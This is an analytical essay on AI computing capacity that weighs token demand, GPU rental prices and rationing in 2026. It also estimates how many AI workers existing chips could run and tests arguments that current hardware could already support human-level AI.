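Epoch AI's case for a coming shortage therefore depends mostly on demand growing faster than supply. It estimates that demand is growing around tenfold a year, while supply, measured by arithmetic capacity, is growing 3.4-fold for a fixed model and prompt length. Memory bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic capacity, by 4.1-fold a year, and according to Epoch AI the chips shipped since 2022 can now together read 70 million terabytes per second.

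The companies' own figures mostly show slower growth in demand. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that customers were using 7 billion tokens a minute through its API, which lets other companies' software call Google's models. A year later, AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reported 32 billion. OpenAI's API went from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026).

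| Tokens processed | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2024 to May 2025 | 49-fold |
| Google, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 7-fold |
| Google, API | October 2025 to October 2026 | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.5-fold, or about 7-fold a year |

These differences greatly affect how long supply would exceed demand. If the Blackwells could serve 31 times the world's demand with medium prompts, and demand grows tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would catch up in about three years. If demand grows 4.6-fold a year, the rate for Google's API, catching up would take over a decade. If demand is already 4 billion output tokens per second, tenfold annual growth would bring it level with supply within five months.

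Heavy users may be a better guide to future demand. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had been doubling roughly every month. That pace would mean 4,000-fold growth in a year, so it can't last long. The researchers also don't pay for their use, so it is weak evidence of what customers would buy.

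Token counts are also a poor measure of computation. A small model that summarises search results can produce a token with a tiny fraction of the computation a large one needs, and companies don't say how many of their tokens come from each. The cost of serving models is also falling. Pichai said that Google cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025, according to Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*. If the unit is a token, Google could serve 4.5 times as many for the same money, and sevenfold growth in tokens would raise its costs by only about half. The figures for cost and token growth don't cover exactly the same period, but they still show that the number of tokens can grow much faster than the need for chips. Cheaper tokens also attract new uses, so the falling cost causes part of the growth.

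### Rents in 2026

Chip rental prices measure scarcity more directly, because they are what people pay for an hour of computing regardless of which model they run. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips available without a contract had sold out. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the contract price was 60% higher in October 2026 than a year before. A 60% rise from $1.70 gives a price of about $2.70 an hour.

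Rental prices rose much more for newer chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the data company Ornn showing that prices rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100 in the year up to late October. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, although chips normally lose value with age. The H200's advantage over the H100 is its memory, so we would expect its price to rise much faster if companies mainly lacked chips for running agents.

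Part of the increase comes from a memory shortage rather than directly from demand for AI, though the AI boom largely caused that shortage. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reported that the price of one Nvidia workstation chip had risen from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000, partly because memory was scarce. When new chips cost more, the owners of old ones can charge more too.

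Recent signs are mixed. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that in late November SpaceX cut its Blackwell rental price for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53. The companies had not commented. Anthropic may want newer chips, since it has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX for computing through 2029. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85 on November 28. Prices seem to have paused at a high level, so the shortage has probably not ended.

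Joining all these numbers into one curve would be a mistake. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices also depend on the length of the contract, the provider and whether the owner may interrupt the work. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily prices on uniform terms around the start of December, which should make later comparisons easier.

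### Quotas, outages and idle chips

Many companies also rationed computing power. In March 2026, Anthropic adjusted its session limits and temporarily doubled what customers could use outside peak hours, and in April GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, according to The Decoder. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, partly to free chips for other products. Anthropic's API worked 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8, which means it was down for about 23 hours. At the 99.99% typical of established cloud companies, outages would have totaled about 13 minutes.

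Providers then began to charge for what people used. From April, Anthropic moved business customers to $20 a seat plus a price per token. *Rising AI demand sees supplies dwindle and costs rise* (Chivers, 2026) noted that bills could triple for some of the heaviest users. Metering should eventually show how much of the earlier demand came from people who wouldn't have paid for what they used.

Pichai (2026) told investors in July's *Q2 2026 earnings call* that "we continue to be supply constrained", and called this a sign of momentum. In October, Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was available only with limited capacity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Executives have a reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply, so the way Google divided computing among its own teams is more convincing evidence. The company paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to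 bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, but later cut his team's computing allocation in favor of another project, according to Hindustan Times. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

These shortages are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that there was plenty of capacity for the world's tokens. The laboratories use many of their chips for training and research, they run models larger than Kimi, and they need enough capacity for the busiest hour of the day. Cloud companies also now often demand multi-year contracts with up to 30% paid in advance, so some customers who fear being left without chips reserve more than they use, which can help cause a shortage. Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) cites a report that 95% of the chip capacity reserved by thousands of organizations was idle. The report comes from Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud capacity and profits from drawing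 attention to waste, and the figure probably doesn't apply to the large laboratories.

### Would better software end the shortage?

Better software lets each chip do more, but chips may stay as scarce as before. If a new method halves the chip time and price of a task, and customers then buy three times as many tasks, they need 50% more chip time than before. Something like this seems to have happened at Google, which had too few chips in 2026 after cutting its serving costs by 78% in one year.

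A much larger improvement could make the shortage worse. If someone found a program with which one H100 could do the work of an employee who costs $50 an hour, employers would want tens or hundreds of millions of H100s at the present rent of about $3 an hour, and they would bid the rent up towards the value of the work. The shortage might then be at its worst just after existing chips had become sufficient for human-level AI. A glut wouldn't prove that the chips were sufficient, since rents would also collapse if customers found AI disappointing.

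Rents are evidence of what chips can do with existing software, but not of what they could do with programs that nobody has written. If companies knew how to get $50 worth of work an hour from an H100, and could do so on a large scale, they would hardly let someone else rent it for $3. The low rent therefore suggests that they can't do this yet, but it isn't conclusive, because firms take time to reorganise their work and many chips are tied up in long contracts.

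## How many AI workers could existing chips run?

The usual way to estimate how many AI workers a stock of chips could run is a single division:

number of workers = available compute ÷ compute per worker.

Estimates of the world's chip sales are probably right to within a factor of two. The compute each AI worker would need is far less certain, because nobody has built a system that can do everything a human worker does. Guesses differ by a factor of ten thousand or more.

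### Dividing by a brain

The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 have a combined peak speed of 4 × 10²² FLOP/s. The simplest calculation divides this by Carlsmith's range for the speed of a human brain. The last row uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' much higher figure.

| One brain, in FLOP/s | Brains at peak speed | Brains at 10% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4 billion | 400 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 40 million | 4 million |
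| 10¹⁷ | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 40 to 400 | 4 to 40 |

The last column is more realistic, because chips that run models spend much of their time idle while data is fetched from memory. If sales stayed on trend, the total reached about 50 million H100e by December 2026, which would multiply every entry by 2.5. That increase is small compared with the ten-thousandfold difference between the first row and the third.

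The table also leaves out memory limits. If every brain had to keep its own synapse strengths on the chips, 20 million H100s could hold only 1,600 to 16,000 brains. The larger numbers are therefore possible only if many workers can share one set of parameters or each worker needs to store far less than a brain does.

### Dividing by tokens

Another approach compares the number of tokens a model writes with the number needed to do a person's daily work, without using the brain as a reference. In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla made this comparison for GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*

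Epoch AI's write-up of the estimate puts OpenAI's capacity at the time at 1.1 million H100e, of which about 480,000 ran models for users. At a utilization of 5% to 30%, those chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably has between 50 and 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures give a similar number. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, which is 16 trillion tokens at an assumed 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter more for other companies' software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

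There are two ways to convert these tokens into workers:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. This gives 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks from METR that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work. This gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The first method treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought, which is often wrong. To do an hour of human work on METR's tasks, GPT-5 needs roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in that hour, but it can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

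About 16 million H100e were probably running at the end of 2025. If all of them had served GPT-5 as productively as OpenAI's did, they could have run about 230 million workers. This figure is very rough because many of those chips are poorly suited to large models. Like the original estimate, it also accounts for slow memory only through the low utilization figure. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* accounts for memory more directly by calculating the number of research agents from memory bandwidth.

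Token counts are a good measure of work only if they leave out text that a model merely rereads. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from stored prompts they have already processed. Google's total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month very likely includes input, so equating it with more than 400 million people thinking for eight hours a day could exaggerate the amount of work several times over.

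### Why the two methods disagree

Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day by Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and got about 100,000 workers, which it described as around 500 times fewer than its own estimate. But its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times as many. Denain and colleagues mention "tens of millions" of workers in the abstract of their post, and a central estimate of 50 million would give the ratio of 500, so the ratio may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

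Even a ratio of 70 is too high, because the 100,000 brains would run day and night, while each of the 7 million workers does only eight hours of work a day. Counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives 350,000 workers, and the ratio falls to 20.

That factor of 20 comes entirely from the compute assigned to each worker. If 10²⁵ FLOP a day supports 7 million workers, each gets 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a working day of 28,800 seconds, or

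1.4 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 28,800 ≈ 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

This is within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the two methods are compatible.

The token method probably gives a lower figure per worker because it covers only work that GPT-5 can do. A brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s also supports everything else a person does, such as seeing, moving and learning a new job over several months. Some tasks are beyond GPT-5 no matter how many tokens it writes. A future model that could do them might be larger, or need to write many more tokens for an hour's work. In that case the same chips would run fewer workers as AI became more capable, unless efficiency improved fast enough to compensate.

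### Earlier estimates

Estimates from 2023 and 2024 were usually of how many copies of a model could run on the chips that had trained it. Davidson calculated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing ten words a second.

A more elaborate attempt from 2024 to count future AGIs considered a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. If the run took 100 days, the cluster would have to sustain about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. The number of AGIs depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the compute each of them needs:

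| Compute per AGI | Number of AGIs |
|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to training compute | 8,000 to 90,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, like a brain | 22 million |
| Stays at GPT-4's level | 6 billion |

The first assumption is too pessimistic. Developers usually use extra training compute for both a larger model and more data, and only the larger model increases the compute needed per token. If they split it evenly, with about twenty training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per token. At 13 tokens a second, the speed used to calculate the figure of 8,000, the cluster could then run about 21 million copies. This is almost the same as the brain-based result, but only by coincidence.

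The third assumption is too optimistic if the first AGI has to think at length before it can match a person. The 2024 attempt allows for this by dividing the population by 10, 100 or even 10,000, since an AGI might need that many times as many tokens as a person for the same work. GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on METR's tasks, which is at the low end of that range, but those are tasks it can already do.

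People also disagreed about which chips to count. Counting only the training cluster assumes that competition or national security would keep a developer from getting many more chips. One critic replied that a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid almost everyone else for computing power, so most of the world's chips would soon be running AI workers. This seems right if the company is free to rent what it can afford, although long contracts would slow it down. It is then fair to estimate the number of AI workers from the training cluster for the first few months and from the world's total supply of chips after that.

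### Agents on the chips of 2027

The newest large estimate, from October 2026, includes many chips that don't exist yet. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, because it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They project how much memory will ship from 2025 through 2027, convert it into a number of GB300s, and multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. They count as one agent a single session that never stops working, using the sort of model that powers Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, two widely used programs for writing software.

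Epoch AI estimates that existing chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee working 40, so together these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, equivalent in hours to 8 billion full-time employees.

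The number of agents a chip can run depends on how fast each one has to work and how long its texts are, so an estimate means little unless it states both. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a test in which many simulated agents work through recorded coding sessions at once. According to NVIDIA, the requests average about 27,000 tokens, and a system passes only if its answers start promptly and arrive above a set speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a 41-fold difference. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which assumes much longer texts, puts the difference at eightfold.

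If Li and Bye used the figure of 57.5 agents per GB300, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s, and each GB300 could run only one to five agents with a frontier model. At that rate, the roughly 6 million Blackwell chips sold by mid-2026 could run 6 to 32 million frontier agents, which would work as many hours as 26 to 130 million employees. This estimate overstates what the Blackwells can do, because some are less powerful than the GB300, but it leaves out all other chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* puts Google's TPUv7 alone at about 14% of the world's capacity for running agents.

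These agents might not be cheap. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Given their range for the number of agents, that implies a price of $9 to $92 per hour of agent time. GPT-5 could complete one of METR's hour-long tasks for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. The price per hour can be much higher than the price per task because an agent may finish several of these tasks, each an hour of human work, in an hour.

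The revenue calculation also shows that demand for all these agents is uncertain. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. One reader objected that the calculation uses current prices, which are falling fast. Lower prices would reduce revenue per agent but might attract more customers. Li and Bye accept that the result could be a glut.

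### Is an agent really a worker?

An agent that works as many hours as four people may do more or less work than they would, depending on the task. 01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million digital employees. It suggests that each could write as much code or as many documents as 10 to 100 people, so together they would match 68 million to 680 million people. But on ordinary desktop software, the same employee would be no faster than a person. The best agent at the time succeeded on 72.7% of the tasks in a standard test, about the same as people, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

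All such conversions from chips to workers apply only to work that AI agents can complete. Epoch AI tested whether frontier models could do some of its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

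A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of a worker's time. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours. If checking the model's work takes two hours and repairing it takes four, the model saves four hours, and a person still has to supervise it. If the errors are hard to find, it may save nothing.

Epoch's trial is better evidence about real jobs than most benchmarks, which tend to use easily graded tasks that developers may have trained for. But a small research institute's work isn't typical of the economy, and models may do much better at routine jobs such as answering simple customer questions. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. Models can therefore replace people on some tasks even if they can't do the whole job.

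Having more agents doesn't help much with the tasks that agents can't do. If a job consists of tasks in fixed proportions and AI takes over 60% of them at no cost, each person can spend all their time on the remaining 40% and produce 2.5 times as much. That limit is the same whether there are 7 million agents or 7 billion. Companies could reorganise jobs to use more of what agents do well, so the real limit might be higher. It would also rise quickly if AI learned the remaining tasks.

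### The economy and AI research

If agents could do every task, the number of agents would matter much more. The table compares the estimates with the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers and with the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at about 10,000 people.

| Estimate | AI workers | Share of the world's workforce | Multiple of AI companies' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
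| OpenAI's chips in 2025, dividing by a brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 350,000 | 0.01% | 35 |
| OpenAI's chips in 2025, dividing by tokens | 7 million | 0.2% | 700 |
| All chips running at the end of 2025, dividing by tokens | 230 million | 7% | 23,000 |
| Memory shipped in 2025–2027, frontier models | 140–700 million | 4–20% | 14,000–70,000 |
| Memory shipped in 2025–2027, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 billion | 230% | 800,000 |

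Seven million AI workers would be too few to transform the world economy by taking over ordinary jobs, even if they could do any of those jobs. Several hundred million would make a large difference. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so adding 140 million AI workers who could do everything those people do would more than double that workforce. It is less clear whether this would cause explosive growth, because much of the economy also depends on physical work.

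In AI research, by contrast, even 350,000 capable workers would greatly outnumber the AI companies' human staff, only some of whom are researchers. How much they would speed up progress depends on whether they could get enough compute for experiments and divide up the work. But if matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips OpenAI used for running models in 2025 could support only about 3,500 workers, fewer than the companies already employ, and at 10²⁰ FLOP/s they could support only three or four.

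## What must be true for existing compute to suffice already?

Nobody has yet built the system that these counts of AI workers assume, so anyone who thinks existing chips are enough must believe that much better software is possible. Most also believe that people could find this software and train it on existing chips.

### A genius on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes has made the most detailed case that human-level AI would run on very little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run AGI at human speed. His AGI must match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology, but he assumes that people already know how to build it and have spent about three years making it efficient. His estimate therefore covers only the compute needed to run a known algorithm.

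Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of synapses and spikes and argues for a value near the low end at each step. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the higher number seems to come from assuming that every neuron has as many connections as the large cells of the cortex. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 10¹⁴ synapses carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second. He allows one FLOP for each signal, where Carlsmith allows up to 100, and cites a model in which a neuron's branches do little more than combine inputs with logical ANDs and ORs. The result is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The PC's graphics chip, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

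Byrnes considers this conservative, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't need to imitate neurons. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, yet good-enough imitations had run its games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain might reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 100, but admits he gives no justification for the number. The people who imitated the console also knew what it was supposed to do, and nobody knows this about the brain in the same detail.

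When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration. He suspects the forecasters imagined a much larger version of existing models. If so, they and Byrnes could both be right, because they were estimating compute for different algorithms.

His estimate of memory is more daring. He guesses that at least 10% of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which works out to a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all of this about 100 times a second.

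In 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes or less, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit. He also conceded that a brain may need far more capacity to learn than to store what it ends up knowing, because it has to keep track of many possible explanations that turn out to be false. He still stood by his 75%.

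Critics reply that a graphics chip would waste most of its work on idle synapses. One critic calculates that the chip would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to do what the brain does with 10¹⁴. Compressing the synapses to fit in a small memory might also require more arithmetic.

Byrnes answers the point about compression by comparing the brain with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and ideas, it performs 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds that he allows for a thought. He estimates that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, however, a pass through GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes about 10¹² FLOP, which is a third as much. It is also unclear why predicting one token should count as a thought. The comparison does suggest that compact storage need not take an enormous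 amount of compute, but 10¹⁴ FLOP/s looks more like an optimistic guess than an upper bound.

### Could the training hardware run many copies?

Another argument for sufficiency is that hardware able to train a human-level system could then run a great many copies of it. For a language model with N parameters, training on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, and a copy that writes r tokens per second needs 2Nr FLOP/s. If training took T seconds, the same chips at the same utilization could afterwards run

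6ND ÷ (T × 2Nr) = 3D ÷ (T × r) copies.

The number of parameters cancels out, so a larger model's training chips can run as many copies of it as a smaller model's chips can, if both models are trained on the same text in the same time. This is why DeepSeek's training chips could run nearly a million copies of its V4 model if arithmetic were the only limit.

Memory limits can invalidate this result, because each copy must store its own intermediate results. Suppose a human-level system has 100 trillion parameters of one byte each, and each copy's intermediate results take up only 1% as much memory as the model. Each copy then needs its own terabyte, and a million copies would fill the memory of about 12 million H100s.

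The argument also doesn't carry over to a system that learns like a person. Byrnes points out that raising a child into a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. To finish 20 years of learning in 100 days, a developer would have to run the system at 73 times human speed, and the same chips could later run just 73 copies at human speed. Byrnes's scenario allows a large fleet because each copy needs so little compute that other people's chips could run it.

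Byrnes doubts that the first human-level systems will barely fit on the largest cluster. Some people expect them to be that inefficient, and think this would prevent a sudden increase in the number of copies. Byrnes argues that researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group might find a much better algorithm and first get it working on the hardware it has. If he is right, there is already a compute overhang. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that developing AGI sooner might be safer because the overhang would be smaller, but that argument is weak if existing gaming PCs are enough.

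### How much do present systems waste?

People who don't want to rely on the brain can argue that today's AI software wastes most of its hardware's capacity. Trask makes an extreme version of this argument in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*. He attributes the waste to the race between laboratories. If training a model takes three months for $100 million or eight months for $10 million, a laboratory that wants to be first may sensibly spend the extra $90 million.

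Trask's largest saving comes from using less of the network for each token. He compares GPT-3 to a librarian who reads every book before saying each word of an answer about chess. DeepSeek's models read only the relevant section, which he counts as a 25- to 50-fold saving. He guesses how many books a section holds and how many pages a book has, and uses those guesses to estimate that a further 4,000- to 39-million-fold saving is possible. Smaller models might save another 10- to 40-fold, and a permanent "cognitive core" that looks up facts elsewhere might remove nearly all training, which he takes to be five-sevenths of the compute that laboratories use. Multiplied together, the savings beyond DeepSeek's come to between 140,000-fold and 5-billion-fold. He considers a saving of 10⁵- to 10⁷-fold very plausible.

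The top of Trask's range, 39 million, is hard to believe. DeepSeek's V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token, and dividing that by 39 million leaves about 1,300. Dividing by 4,000 leaves a less implausible 12 million, but Trask got the 4,000 figure from libraries, not from a network. He calls his estimates crude. They also concern the compute needed for what models can already do, so even a correct figure wouldn't show how much compute is needed for an ability that no model has yet.

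There is better evidence that software can hold back an existing model. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes a small open model of 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model kept miscopying function names. It solved 7% once Dettmers made the surrounding software search for the nearest correct name, 14% once he also made sure that its tool commands ended properly, and 24% after further fixes of this kind. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 25%. These fixes helped a weak model nearly match a stronger one on a single test, and Dettmers doesn't claim that they would improve the best models.

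AI chips are also often underused. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises an argument by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level software for AI chips. According to Fu, leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and running a model often reaches less than 10%. Perfect use of the hardware would make training only about five times faster, so a millionfold saving would have to come almost entirely from better algorithms.

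### The premises

Someone who says that existing compute is enough to transform the economy has to accept all of the following:

1. Running one human-level system takes few enough chips to be affordable.
2. Training it takes no more compute than existing chips can supply.
3. Some algorithm achieves this efficiency in both training and use.
4. People can discover that algorithm with the compute they have for experiments.
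5. Neither data nor memory runs out first.
6. Whoever finds the algorithm can get the chips.

A weaker claim is that existing chips would suffice if somebody knew how to use them. It doesn't require anyone to discover the method or have access to the chips. Byrnes's 75% applies to a still weaker claim, which assumes the algorithm is known and excludes training.

### Could all the world's chips train it?

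If all of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 had worked on one training run for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, at 30% utilization, they would have performed

2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 10²⁹ FLOP.

The table compares this with some estimated requirements, which range from about 10²⁴ FLOP for one human lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution. The first two rows assume a new algorithm that learns like a brain. The others account for algorithms improving threefold a year up to 2025, which lowers the evolution anchor from 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10³⁸.

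| Requirement | FLOP | H100e needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years of learning at Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²² | 12 |
| 32 years of learning at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 200 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 |
| Cotra's short-horizon anchor | 4 × 10²⁸ | 8 million |
| Year-long software tasks, by extrapolation | 10³¹ | 2 billion |
| Cotra's medium-horizon anchor | 10³² | 20 billion |
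| Davidson's threshold for all cognitive tasks | 4 × 10³³ | 800 billion |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 4 × 10³⁸ | 80 million billion |

Whether existing compute suffices depends mainly on how much experience the system needs. For people, learning takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of work. Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, suggested that for AI it might take several hundred million times as much. For a system that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, training takes 6 × 10²² FLOP at a ratio of 20, but 10³⁰ at a ratio of 300 million, which is ten times what all the chips could do in 100 days. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Some people think a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, and that humans stop early only because they die. If so, the human ratio is low because people are undertrained, though 20 years of learning is still enough to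 make an engineer.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters nearly as much. If algorithms improved tenfold a year rather than threefold from 2020 to 2025, the medium-horizon requirement falls to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which the world's chips could have supplied in about ten months.

Details about the chips matter less. The figure of 10²⁹ uses the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers. Using its peak for 16-bit numbers, which developers have long used for training, would halve the total, and Fu's 20% utilization would cut it by another third, to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Newer chips are faster still with 4-bit numbers, but models learn better in some formats than in others. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that a model needed 36% more tokens in one 4-bit format, MXFP4, than in NVIDIA's own to reach the same loss. A single FLOP total hides such differences, and *The case for more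 fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that peak speed is becoming a poor guide to the compute available to AI as hardware diversifies.

No developer controls anything like the whole stock, and even OpenAI used less than a tenth of it. Renting 20 million H100s for 100 days would cost about $130 billion at the October 2026 price, even if such a large order didn't raise the price. A factor of ten or so matters a great deal to a developer, but it is small compared with the 16 orders of magnitude between the first and last rows of the table.

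### Does the algorithm exist, and can anyone find it?

The best reason to believe a far more efficient learning algorithm is possible is that people learn from so little data. Byrnes thinks that much of what evolution built into the brain is a network design and some settings, which a small team could find by trial and error. Others think evolution filled the brain with intricate machinery, equivalent to millions of lifetimes of learning before birth. If so, programmers would have to reproduce that machinery or run an equivalent amount of training.

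In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that there isn't much left to find. He says that any useful network has to combine nearby information and bring together distant information, and that the transformer does both almost as efficiently as physics allows. This may be a good argument about the efficiency of each step, but it doesn't show that a network has to learn so little from each example, which is where the brain seems to have its greatest advantage.

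Whether people can discover the algorithm with the compute they have depends heavily on how much compute each training run takes. If one lifetime of learning takes 12 H100s for 100 days, a laboratory with 12,000 could train a thousand designs for a full lifetime each in that time. If a lifetime takes 10²⁹ FLOP, a single attempt uses all the chips in the world. Researchers might still learn from smaller runs, but some improvements appear only at large scale.

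Another objection is that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its algorithm. Many people expect AGI soon because language models have improved so fast, and someone who thinks language models will fall short needs a different reason to expect it within five or ten years. This is a good objection to a confident early date, but it doesn't settle whether existing chips would be enough once someone found the algorithm.

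### Data, memory and access

Data is unlikely to run short for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but it could easily limit a scaled-up language model. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁹ FLOP is best used to train a model with 29 trillion parameters on 580 trillion tokens, about 18 times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4. Developers would probably have to generate much of that text or repeat it.

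Byrnes lists memory among the most likely ways he could be badly wrong. If synapses are what we should count, one system might need 10 to 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 125 to 1,250 H100s. Jacob Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought that even training would take about a thousand graphics chips, because of memory rather than arithmetic. An AI company could easily buy a thousand chips, though a hobbyist could not, so this objection makes the system more expensive for a company but not impossible.

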